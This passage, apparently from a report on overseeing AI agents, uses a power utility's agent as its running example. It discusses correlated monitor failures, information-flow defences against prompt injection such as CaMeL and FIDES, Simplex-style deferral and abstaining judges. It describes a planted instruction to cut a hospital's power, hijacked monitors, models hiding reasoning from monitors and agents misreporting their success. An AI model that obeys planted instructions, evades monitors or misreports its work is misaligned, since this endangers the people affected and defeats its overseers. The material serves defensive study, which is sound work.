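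Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that two models share an error without knowing the right answers. They gave the models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the text answers that two models agreed on were wrong, and this check could prove a shared error in between 2% and 11%. Most of the other shared errors were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false claim and at least one also rejected the true one. Training a model to be consistent would therefore make the check less useful without necessarily making the model more accurate.

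A detector was then trained to rank the claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be false. It ranked a false claim above a true one about 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only about 65% of the time on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Using both models' activations worked no better than using the better model's alone. This is another reason for an operator to spend money on a single, more accurate monitor before adding a second of the same quality.

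### From judging to monitoring

None of these judges was monitoring a live system, so their φ may not apply to monitors. The closest figure comes from Yang's two judges of dangerous actions, whose misses imply a φ of about 0.44. That is close to Kohli's average, but it describes only one pair. At a φ of 0.39, two monitors at the utility would both miss about 2.1% of harmful actions, or one every 47 days. If their misses were independent, they would both miss one every 400 days.

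An operator should measure φ on harmful actions only. The judging studies count every wrong answer as an error, but the utility's monitor raises about 2,000 false alarms for every miss, so a φ calculated from all its errors would reflect false alarms almost entirely. Two monitors might well miss the same harmful actions while raising different false alarms.

The voting rule also matters. Kohli's panels used a majority vote, in which weak judges can outvote a strong one. Under the "either of two" rule, adding a weak second monitor can't increase misses unless its false alarms force the operator to raise the thresholds. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared panels drawn from 24 monitors at low false alarm rates. It found that mixing model families brought no measurable benefit at equal skill, and that no panel weighted for low correlation beat the best single monitor.

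Kohli warns that correlations may be different in work such as code review. They could be lower there, because many of the language items were matters of opinion, whereas a command that cuts power to a hospital plainly does harm. They could also be higher, because several monitors may all be reading the same incomplete record, whereas a sentence pair contains everything the judge needs. Nobody chose the language items to fool the judges, so the judges' average φ may understate how often monitors would fail together against an agent that deliberately picks actions that are hard to judge.

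### Different models or different evidence?

Suppose the utility's agent issues a command to open switch 14. On most days this is harmless, but today the hospital's other supply line is down for repairs, so opening the switch will cut the hospital's power. Because the command is the same on both days, monitors from every company will miss the danger if they see only the command. If 2% of harmful actions are of this kind, no number of such monitors can bring the combined miss rate below 2%. A simple program that reads the repair schedule could catch all of these actions.

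*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), a study of payment approvals, found that wrongful approvals spread among monitors that read the same record, even across model families, but not to monitors that read other records. Giving monitors different evidence can therefore remove a cause of shared failure that using different models can't.

Payments suit this approach because a company can compare an invoice with its own list of suppliers. Many of an agent's actions have no such independent record. If an agent writes a new program, a monitor may have only the program and the agent's explanation to read. Dividing the evidence between monitors also means that each one sees less. OpenAI found that monitors did better when they could read the agent's chain of thought along with its actions, so a monitor limited to actions would probably miss more. But it couldn't be persuaded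 by the agent's account of its actions, as METR's models were when they read transcripts. The utility could reasonably give one monitor everything and a second one only the commands and the state of the grid.

Outside cases like payments, it is still mostly unknown whether using different evidence makes monitors' errors more independent than using different models does. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models' text answers with pairs of probes on the models' activations. At the same rate of accepting claims, the probes shared fewer errors (9.1% against 13.3%), but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers. This does not settle the question, because both members of each pair read the same kind of evidence. A pair of one text reader and one probe might do better.

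### Four surfaces that could degrade together

The UK AI Security Institute has mapped the kinds of evidence available to a monitor. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a report from May 2026, lists four "oversight surfaces":

- internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works
- the chain of thought, or reasoning text
- external actions
- messages between agents

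*Loss of Oversight*, the full report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, governments, NGOs and universities. It divides the subject somewhat differently, into five sources of information, including how a model stores its memories and whether training has made it honest. Its central finding is that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers act.

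Each surface has its own weakness. Reasoning text is currently the most informative, but it would disappear if developers switched to models that reason entirely in their internal activations. The experts disagreed about whether such models will become standard. Actions will always be available to monitor, but they reveal less, and monitoring them works best when the harm is obvious. Tools for reading activations are promising, though only simple ones such as probes have begun to enter regular use. Messages between agents are readable because today's agents write to each other in text, but they may not always do so.

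The summary describes more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse and warns that these pressures "could compound". A single change can affect several surfaces. If future agents reasoned, stored memories and communicated in lists of numbers, a monitor would lose both the reasoning text and the messages. A model that recognizes tests and behaves well during them could make every monitor's test results less trustworthy. The Institute also warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed because many of the relevant properties are not routinely tracked.

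A change in the agent can raise the miss rate of a pair of monitors by a larger factor than it raises either monitor's own. Suppose a monitor of the agent's reasoning misses 5% of harmful actions, a monitor of its actions misses 15%, and their errors are independent. Together they miss 0.75%, or one harmful action every 133 days. If a new version of the agent doubles both miss rates, the pair misses 3%, four times as many, or one every 33 days. If the reasoning text disappears, only the action monitor is left, and the utility misses about one harmful action a week.

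Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, performs better than its predecessors but is also better at avoiding monitoring.

Jordan Taylor, who co-wrote the report, says in a LessWrong summary that it recommends developers keep the most informative and fragile surfaces out of training. If a developer penalizes a model whenever its reasoning text looks suspicious, the model may learn to write innocent-looking text while behaving as before, and the monitor that reads the text loses its value. A surface left out of training can still serve as a check, provided that it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the surfaces used in training. Taylor personally recommends that researchers find out which monitoring approaches are likely to "degrade simultaneously for the same reasons". The utility's engineers would find this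 more useful than another comparison of model brands, because they could use it to choose which two monitors to keep when they can afford only two.

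## Can limits on data flow protect a system whose monitor is fooled?

Better or additional monitors make it less likely that a harmful action gets through, while data routing limits how much harm is possible when one does. Its rules, enforced by ordinary code, determine which data may reach which model and which action. In the simplest case, the power utility's agent has no password for the switches, so it can't open one even if it or its monitor makes a mistake.

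### Permissions, labels and checks

Security engineers start from least privilege, the principle that each part of a system gets only the access its job requires. An agent that only reads meters needs no permission to open switches. But permissions are too coarse for an agent with several jobs. If the utility's agent reads suppliers' messages and adjusts voltages, it needs permission to do both, and somebody who plants an instruction in a message may get the agent to change a voltage.

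Planting instructions in this way is called prompt injection, a term the programmer Simon Willison coined. It exploits the same weakness that lets somebody hijack a monitor. Willison writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one category of text while safely applying them to another.

Labels keep trusted and untrusted data apart by recording where it came from. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything computed from several pieces of data gets the strictest combination of their labels:

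trusted + untrusted = untrusted

readers {A, B, C} + readers {B, C, D} = readers {B, C}

Software can't reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its answer, so it normally labels the answer according to everything the model read. A summary of an engineer's note and a supplier's message is therefore labeled untrusted, and only people who may read both can receive it.

Before the agent acts, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. One policy might allow a voltage change only if the decision was based entirely on trusted data. Another might allow an email only if every recipient is permitted to read everything in it. The code does not interpret the text, so the wording cannot change the result. The monitor's score does not affect the result either.

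### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds a whole agent around these ideas. It follows an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts. If a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be emailed to Julie, a colleague, the steps are:

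1. A privileged model reads the request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarized and emails the result to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.
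4. The interpreter keeps track of where the summary came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the policy. If Julie may not read the notes, it refuses.

CaMeL completes the agent's plan before any model reads untrusted text, so a planted instruction can't add a step to it. Its policies then limit what untrusted data can do within the planned steps.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) sorted 144 combinations of task and attack in a simulated bank by the protection each required. In 97, the attack needed a step that the plan would not normally contain, such as a payment during a task that only summarizes transactions. In the other 47, the plan might already contain every step the attack needed. If the task is to pay a bill, for example, an attacker only has to change the account number, which a fixed plan does not prevent.

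Untrusted data can also influence which planned steps run. If the program emails Julie when the notes mention a deadline and emails someone else when they don't, whoever wrote the notes can choose who gets the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It gives much less control than writing the plan, but it matters if one branch is dangerous.

### What the protection costs

Most researchers test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software. To test security, they plant malicious instructions in the data the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026) includes a run of an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the sixteen banking tasks, three times each, with its policies off and then on. Their results below are for GPT-5.2, and the attack counts cover only the runs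 that finished.

| Test of CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All of AgentDojo | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Banking, policies off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| Banking, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |

In the banking test, turning on the policies reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half and the number of successful attacks by one. This result may understate the policies' benefit, because the attacks came from a fixed list and the policies are meant for attacks that are not on it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their version of the benchmark without CaMeL, but they warn against concluding that it would resist stronger ones.

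CaMeL fails some tasks because its privileged model writes the plan before CaMeL reads the data. An ordinary agent can fetch a second file if the first one shows that it's needed, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan allowed for it. The plan also depends on the format of each tool's results, so engineers must document those formats in advance.

In some industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues saw a helper agent return data for similar machines or dates when it couldn't find the data requested. The main program had already been written, and it carried on with the wrong data. At the utility, the agent might adjust one transformer using another's readings, even without an attacker.

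Better models lose fewer tasks to these problems. On the maintenance tasks, CaMeL without policies lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models may help less with losses caused by the policies. With policies on, each of the two models that Garby and colleagues tested in CaMeL completed 18 of the 48 banking runs, because the rules made many of the tasks impossible.

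CaMeL also uses more computing than an unprotected agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o.

### Gaps in the label tracking

The guarantee depends on the interpreter attaching the right labels. Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter fails to label a value that a secret has influenced indirectly. They also note that label tracking does not cover the code that restarts failed runs, so information can leak from one attempt to the next.

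They therefore built a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its label tracking has no such gaps. Roughly, the theorem is that changing the untrusted data cannot change the probabilities of the trusted results, except by preventing the program from finishing. The same holds for secret data and public results.

Their agent, Randori, completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. It did this partly through endorsement, which means accepting a specific piece of untrusted data for a specific use. The planning model writes any endorsements into the plan before it sees the data. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the task was to pay whatever a file said to pay, and the attacker had replaced the file. No label could have distinguished the false bill from a real one, since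 both would have come from the same untrusted source.

### FIDES and newer designs

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, uses a planner that chooses one step at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. The software hides untrusted results from the planner in variables. The planner can open a variable if it needs the contents, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policies bar it from most consequential actions.

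The design also lets the planner ask a quarantined model about the variable, and the model must answer in a fixed form such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on it. In the tests below, the quarantined model gave free-form answers instead. The results show the percentage of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o.

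| | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES with policies | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either, once the researchers had discounted cases that the benchmark misjudged. The policies therefore provide the security, and hiding data in variables recovers some of the lost usefulness. On average, the ordinary agent completed 84% of the tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's lead under the policies grew from 8 points to 16.

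Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that such comparisons make the unprotected agent look better than it is, because in practice a person has to approve its consequential actions. They measured the share of tasks that agents completed without asking a person for approval. With the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24%, and FIDES completed 50%. Their own design, Prudentia, reached 59% by telling the planner the policies so that it can plan around them.

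Prudentia can also have a person endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the person gets one request instead of ten. With the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed nearly as many tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person stops every harmful request. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A mistaken endorsement would also release ten actions at once. But people who get fewer requests may judge each one better. The utility could allow endorsement for meter data and still require separate approval for every command that opens a switch.

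Other designs from 2026 make different compromises. *SecureClaw*, which lets the agent decide step by step, completed 59 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, but CaMeL had a lower rate of successful attacks. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a version based on CaMeL added 1.88 times the tokens of an unprotected agent, while one based on FIDES added 29.6 times. The FIDES version resends the full history to the planner at every step, so long tasks use a very large number of tokens.

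Google has built some of these ideas into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that keeps two lists of websites for each task, one that the agent may read and one where it may also click and type. If a site is on neither list, the browser can withhold its content from the agent. The first release used only the second list.

### A supplier's message at the utility

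An engineer asks the utility's agent to read a supplier's message about transformer T7 and apply the voltage setting it recommends. T7 is set to 11.0 kilovolts, and the supplier recommends 11.1. Somebody has tampered with the message, so it also contains an instruction to open switch 14 and cut the hospital's power. The utility uses a design like CaMeL, with these limits:

| Part | May read | May do |
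|---|---|---|
| Privileged model | The engineer's request and the list of tools | Write the plan |
| Quarantined model | The supplier's message | Return one number |
| Interpreter | The plan, the data and the labels | Run the plan and refuse calls that break a policy |
| Monitor | The proposed change and the state of the grid | Raise an alarm |
| Setting tool | The command and the engineer's approval | Set T7 to between 10.9 and 11.1 kilovolts, once a day |

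If everything works, the privileged model writes a plan to fetch the message, extract the voltage and apply it. The quarantined model returns 11.1, which the interpreter labels as untrusted because it came from the message. The policy requires an engineer's approval for untrusted values, so the software shows the engineer the old setting, the new one and its source. The quarantined model can only return a number, so it cannot pass on the instruction about switch 14.

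The hospital keeps its power even if every model is wrong. The privileged model adds a step to open switch 14, but the interpreter has no tool for opening switches in this task. The quarantined model returns 14 kilovolts, but the setting tool rejects the value because it is out of range. The hijacked monitor gives every action a score of 0, but neither check uses the score.

A wrong setting between 10.9 and 11.1 kilovolts is still possible if the engineer approves it, so the utility should choose a range in which every value is tolerable. A stricter policy could require all settings to come from trusted data, but then the agent could never do this job, because the recommended voltage always comes from the supplier.

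These rules also reduce how much depends on the monitor, because unlike review and rollback they don't wait for its alarm. If u is the share of harmful actions that the rules leave possible and m is the monitor's miss rate on those actions, then

share that gets past both = u × m

If the rules block 80% of harmful actions and the monitor misses its usual 5% of the rest, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the monitor misses everything, 20% do. The 1% may be too low, since the actions the rules still allow are probably less blatant and harder for the monitor to recognize.

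The formula is also no guide to deliberate attacks. An attacker who knows the rules will attempt only what they permit, so u is effectively 1 and the rules don't reduce the share of attempts that succeed. They still limit how much harm each success can do. The engineers should therefore judge the rules' protection against deliberate harm by the worst action they permit, not by the share of attempts they block.

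### What should a monitor be allowed to read?

A monitor that reads untrusted text needs the same limits as any other model. It should have no tools, so that a hijacked monitor can only return a wrong score. Its operators can also restrict what it reads.

In Chrome, one model plans the agent's actions from web pages, and a separate model called the User Alignment Critic approves or rejects each action. Parker explains that the critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. The critic has less context than the planner, but its job is simpler. Anthropic similarly limits the automated reviewer in Claude Code, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own messages or tool results.

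Untrusted text can still reach such a monitor inside a command, because the agent writes the command after reading the text. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same problem between agents. When CaMeL protected each agent separately, one agent could include untrusted text in its instructions to another, which then treated the text as trusted. Across five models, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still succeeded used this route. The researchers stopped these attacks too by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels attached as data moved between agents.

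A monitor is another model that receives material from an agent, so it too should get its instructions from the operator through one channel and its evidence through another. Separation is less effective for a monitor than for a planner, however, because the monitor has to read the evidence to judge it. Fixed fields offer more protection. If the utility's agent tries to open switch 14, the monitor could receive this record:

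| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Open | Control software |
| Target | Switch 14 | Control software |
| Requested by an engineer | No | Work order |
| Data behind the decision | Untrusted | Interpreter's labels |
| Hospital's other supply line | Out of service | Repair schedule |

Each value in the record is a number or a choice from a fixed list. A choice among 16 options carries at most four bits (log₂ 16), whereas a 500-character free-text explanation is long enough to contain an instruction. The record also includes the repair schedule entry that makes this command dangerous today.

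The software that carries out a command should record it, so that none of the fields comes from the agent's own account. An agent might falsely report that it had only tested the switch, much as some coding agents in Zhang's study misreported their success.

Some facts exist only in untrusted documents, and a quarantined model has to extract them. Costa and colleagues note that an instruction planted in a document could still make the model return an empty summary. Restricting the model's output to a fixed field keeps the instruction from reaching the monitor, but the value in that field may be false.

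Restricting what a monitor reads keeps it from seeing the agent's chain of thought. Engineers also can't reduce a long program to a few fields without losing what makes it dangerous. The utility could therefore pair a monitor that reads everything with one that reads only the fields and misses, say, 15% of harmful actions. If someone hijacks the first, the second still catches 85%, provided that the first can't cancel the second's alarms.

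### Who writes the policies?

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to decide what the code should forbid. Carlucci and colleagues used the same method to study oversight at AI developers. In the paper's example, a calendar agent leaks private information even though there is no attacker and each tool works as intended. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting but mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues.

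The analysts list the people whom the agent affects, what each could lose and which behavior could cause the loss. They then turn the results into rules that code can check, at four levels. Applied to the utility, the levels might look like this:

- **Forbid:** opening a switch that carries the hospital's only supply
- **Require:** notifying the control room after every voltage change
- **Allow:** reading meters
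- **Ask:** applying a setting that a supplier recommends

Doshi and colleagues checked their rules in a formal model of the calendar agent. Software searched every sequence of steps up to a set length and found leaks of private data without the rules and none with them. They had not yet built the system that would enforce the rules in a real agent. They also point out that labelling data by hand takes a lot of work, and propose that every tool declare how confidential and how trustworthy its data is. The usefulness of the approach would then depend on those declarations being correct.

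Rules about single actions can miss harm caused by a combination of actions. For example, it may be safe to open either of two switches alone, but opening both may leave the hospital without power. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL has no general language for rules about a whole run, and adds temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen before or after something else, or eventually. An engineer could use it to require that any switch the agent opens for repairs is later closed.

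The policies and the interpreter can also become single points of failure. If an engineer types 111 instead of 11.1 as the upper limit for T7, the range check stops protecting against high voltages, and nothing looks wrong until someone tests it. But they are better to depend on than an AI model, because ordinary code always gives the same answer to the same input. An engineer can send the setting tool a command for 14 kilovolts and confirm that it refuses. No comparable test can show that a language model will resist every wording of a planted instruction.

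### When the planner may be the problem

CaMeL trusts the language model that acts as its planner, although a news report that Schneier (2025) quotes in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* says it treats language models as "fundamentally untrusted components". Kolluri and colleagues state that CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all treat the user, the planner and the tools as trusted, and only outside data as untrusted. This assumption is reasonable for CaMeL against an outside attacker, because its planner never reads the attacker's text.

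The utility, however, has a monitor because the agent itself might attempt harm. If the agent writes the plan, fixing the plan in advance doesn't protect the utility, because the plan may include the harmful step from the start. The integrity labels don't help either, because they mark the planner's own decisions as trusted. A decision to open switch 14 would therefore satisfy a policy that requires a trusted decision.

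Least privilege still works, because it doesn't depend on the planner's intentions. Garby and colleagues prove that in their language even a fully compromised planner can do only what the tools and their checks allow, as long as it can't endorse untrusted data. Randori's planner can normally endorse such data. When the researchers removed that ability, the number of banking runs completed with the model Qwen3.7-plus fell from 36 to 30 out of 48. An operator who doubts the planner should probably accept that loss and leave endorsement to a person. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also tests its checks assuming the model is already compromised, which is closer to the utility's worry than the usual AgentDojo test.

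The utility could instead let a weaker, trusted model write the plan and give the strong agent the quarantined role. The agent could then study a fault and recommend a voltage, but it could not choose the steps or send commands. The agent would be less useful to the utility, since CaMeL tends to cause a larger drop in completed tasks when the planner is weaker.

The arrangement also suits some jobs better than others. An agent restoring power after a storm has to choose each step based on the last, and it needs permission to open and close the switches that supply the hospital. It couldn't do the job with narrow permissions, but broad ones would leave the monitor as the main protection against a harmful choice. Doshi and colleagues accept that it may be right to give agents very little autonomy in safety-critical settings, or not to use them there at all.

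## When should an action be handed to a more trusted system?

Deferral means handing an action or decision to a more trusted model, a simpler verified system or a person. The power utility can use it for the riskiest choices even when an agent needs broad permissions, as it does to restore power after a storm. How much deferral helps depends on what triggers the handover and how often the more trusted system is wrong.

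### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers developed a version of deferral long before language models. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that selects between them. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes it as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

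*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program try first, through a small verified module that allows it to rearrange the items but not to add, delete or change any. The module then checks the order in one pass through the list. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the sorting, so the result is always correct.

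A command to an aircraft is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is right. In Sha's solution, the switch accepts any command that would leave the aircraft in a condition the simple controller could still stabilize, and rejects the rest. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

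### Acting while recovery is still possible

Simplex belongs to a family of methods called run-time assurance, in which a system checks an unverified controller's commands during operation and replaces the unsafe ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a rescue from May 2016. A student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system compared the path of a recovery maneuver with the terrain below and acted when the two were about to meet, so it did not need to detect that the pilot was unconscious.

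The comparison matters because a system can be unharmed and already beyond saving. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it. If the car is a distance d from the wall, moves at speed v and can brake at a rate a, it is recoverable only if

v² / 2a < d

At 100 miles an hour (44.7 meters a second) and a braking rate of 8 meters per second squared, the car needs about 125 meters to stop. If the switch checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 4.5 meters between checks, so the switch has to start braking while about 130 meters remain. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general version of this precaution, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the most the system could change in one time step.

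The switch therefore needs information on the system's current state, the effect of the proposed command, how long everything takes, and which states the simple controller can recover from. The last is often the hardest to establish, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies it as the limiting factor in a safe switching rule. If engineers overestimate the recoverable region, the switch acts too late. If they underestimate it, the switch interrupts good work, which can also be dangerous. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn the F-16 system off after a single false recovery. Its designers had test pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that a recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds to spare does not count as a nuisance.

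Simplex also depends on its switch. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex is safe only if the switch and the simple backup controller both run correctly in every control cycle, and that a crash in the operating system beneath them could stop either. Simplex therefore moves the single point of failure from software that nobody can verify to software small enough to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) later proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller, so that even a neural network can serve as the backup.

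### Where the analogy with AI agents breaks down

The guarantee in Simplex holds whether the complex controller gives a bad command deliberately or by mistake, which is what an operator who doubts an agent wants. The utility could use the same approach for its switches. Before each switching command runs, a verified program would calculate the resulting state of the grid and refuse any command that would leave the hospital without power or that the utility couldn't reverse in time.

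This works because engineers have good equations for a power grid. They lack such equations for most of what agents do, such as writing software or answering customers, so a switch can't calculate whether an action would lead to an unrecoverable state. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a 2026 position paper, argues that nobody can list the possible failures of a language-model agent in advance. A backup controller also can't undo some failures, such as an agent emailing a confidential file to a stranger.

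*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still recommends Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large AI models, because it separates what a model is capable of doing from what it is allowed to do. But the paper lists serious obstacles. Somebody has to turn an instruction like "maintain a safe distance" into conditions a program can check. If a car's perception model misses a pedestrian, a verified check that relies on that model's output will pass a fatal command. And when engineers find a switching threshold by testing, they have evidence that it is safe but no guarantee.

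There is also seldom a simple, verified program that could take over the agent's job. The usual fallback is to refuse the action or wait, which is fine when the agent is partway through writing a program but may not be when it is partway through restoring a power grid. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) says it is an open question how to adapt such methods to language-driven controllers. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial advice from language models, borrows the separation between proposing and approving but acknowledges that it doesn't inherit the formal guarantees. An agent with a trusted monitor lacks them too, because the monitor, which takes the place of the switch in Simplex, is a model that nobody can verify.

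### Judges that abstain

Researchers on AI judges have tried to get a different kind of guarantee, a statistical one. In selective prediction, a model answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains, leaving the decision to something else. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply this to models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. A cheap judge goes first. If its confidence is below a threshold λ, the case moves to a stronger judge, and if the strongest one is also unsure, nobody answers. For each judge, the aim is that

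P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the share of disagreement the user will tolerate.

To set λ, Jung and colleagues use a few hundred human-labeled cases. They start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge is wrong on the cases that pass. Because a small sample may understate the true error rate, they calculate an upper bound, the highest true error rate still reasonably compatible with the count. They allow a chance δ that this bound is too low. Suppose 100 cases pass, the judge is wrong on five, and δ is 10%. The bound is then 9.1%, which is acceptable if α is 10%. With seven errors it would be 11.5%, which is too high. They keep lowering the threshold and stop just before the bound first exceeds α. The inequality then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With several judges, each gets an equal share of δ, so the guarantee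 also covers the whole cascade.

The method works with any reasonable measure of confidence, but a poor measure makes the judges abstain more often. Models were overconfident when asked how confident they were, and also when confidence was measured by the probabilities they gave their answers. Jung and colleagues got better results by showing the judge examples of different people's preferences, having it predict each person's choice, and measuring how much the predictions agreed.

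They tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with δ at 10%, repeating each test on 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Material | Target agreement | Cases the cascade judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of online posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers to real users | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J, a set of tests for judges | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

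When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot answers and 63% of the Auto-J cases. Setting its threshold by its observed error rate, with no allowance for chance, met the target in only about half the runs. With a target of 80% on the chatbot answers, one version of the cascade judged 78% of the cases for about a fifth of what GPT-4 would have cost. But something else has to decide the cases that the cascade leaves, which were more than a third of the total in every row of the table.

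The guarantee assumes that later cases come from the same source as the labeled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating the cascade on answers from some chatbots and evaluating it on answers from others. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. An agent that tried to fool the judge would violate the assumption far more seriously.

Agreement with the engineers is also the wrong thing to guarantee for a monitor. At the utility, a monitor that approved every action would agree with them 99.99% of the time, so the utility would have to calibrate the threshold on harmful actions alone.

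### When the monitor chooses what to hand over

The utility could apply the same idea by having the monitor pass on actions it is unsure about. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at a score of 60 and now sends any action scoring between 50 and 60 to a more trusted system. If 2% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones score in that range, misses fall from 5% to 3% and reviews rise by about 100 a day. The extra reviews are worthwhile for catching harmful actions the monitor is unsure about, but it confidently scores the other 3% as harmless, so no one else sees them. If someone has hijacked the monitor, it gives every harmful action a low score and hands over none.

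According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automatic mode falls back to asking the user for approval after the reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This helps when the agent keeps trying actions that the reviewer recognizes as risky, but dangerous commands that the reviewer lets through don't count toward either limit.

### Triggers that do not use the score

Ordinary code can also hand an action to the trusted system when the monitor hasn't flagged it. The code can select every action of a certain class, such as any command that opens or closes a switch, or it can pick actions at random. It can also select any action that two systems disagree about.

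Suppose the class contains 500 of the utility's 10,000 daily actions and 90% of the harmful ones. The monitor is then the only safeguard for the remaining 10%, and with one harmful action a day it misses

1 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 a day

or one every 200 days, compared with one every 20 days before. The table compares this with the other triggers. It assumes for now that the trusted system never errs, that a second monitor also misses 5%, and that the two monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average in Kohli's panel of judges.

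| Trigger | Handed over each day | Missed each day | Missed each day if the monitor is hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Uncertain score | 100 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Random 5% of actions | 500 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
| Two monitors disagree | 120 | 0.021 | 0.05 |
| Fixed class | 500 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

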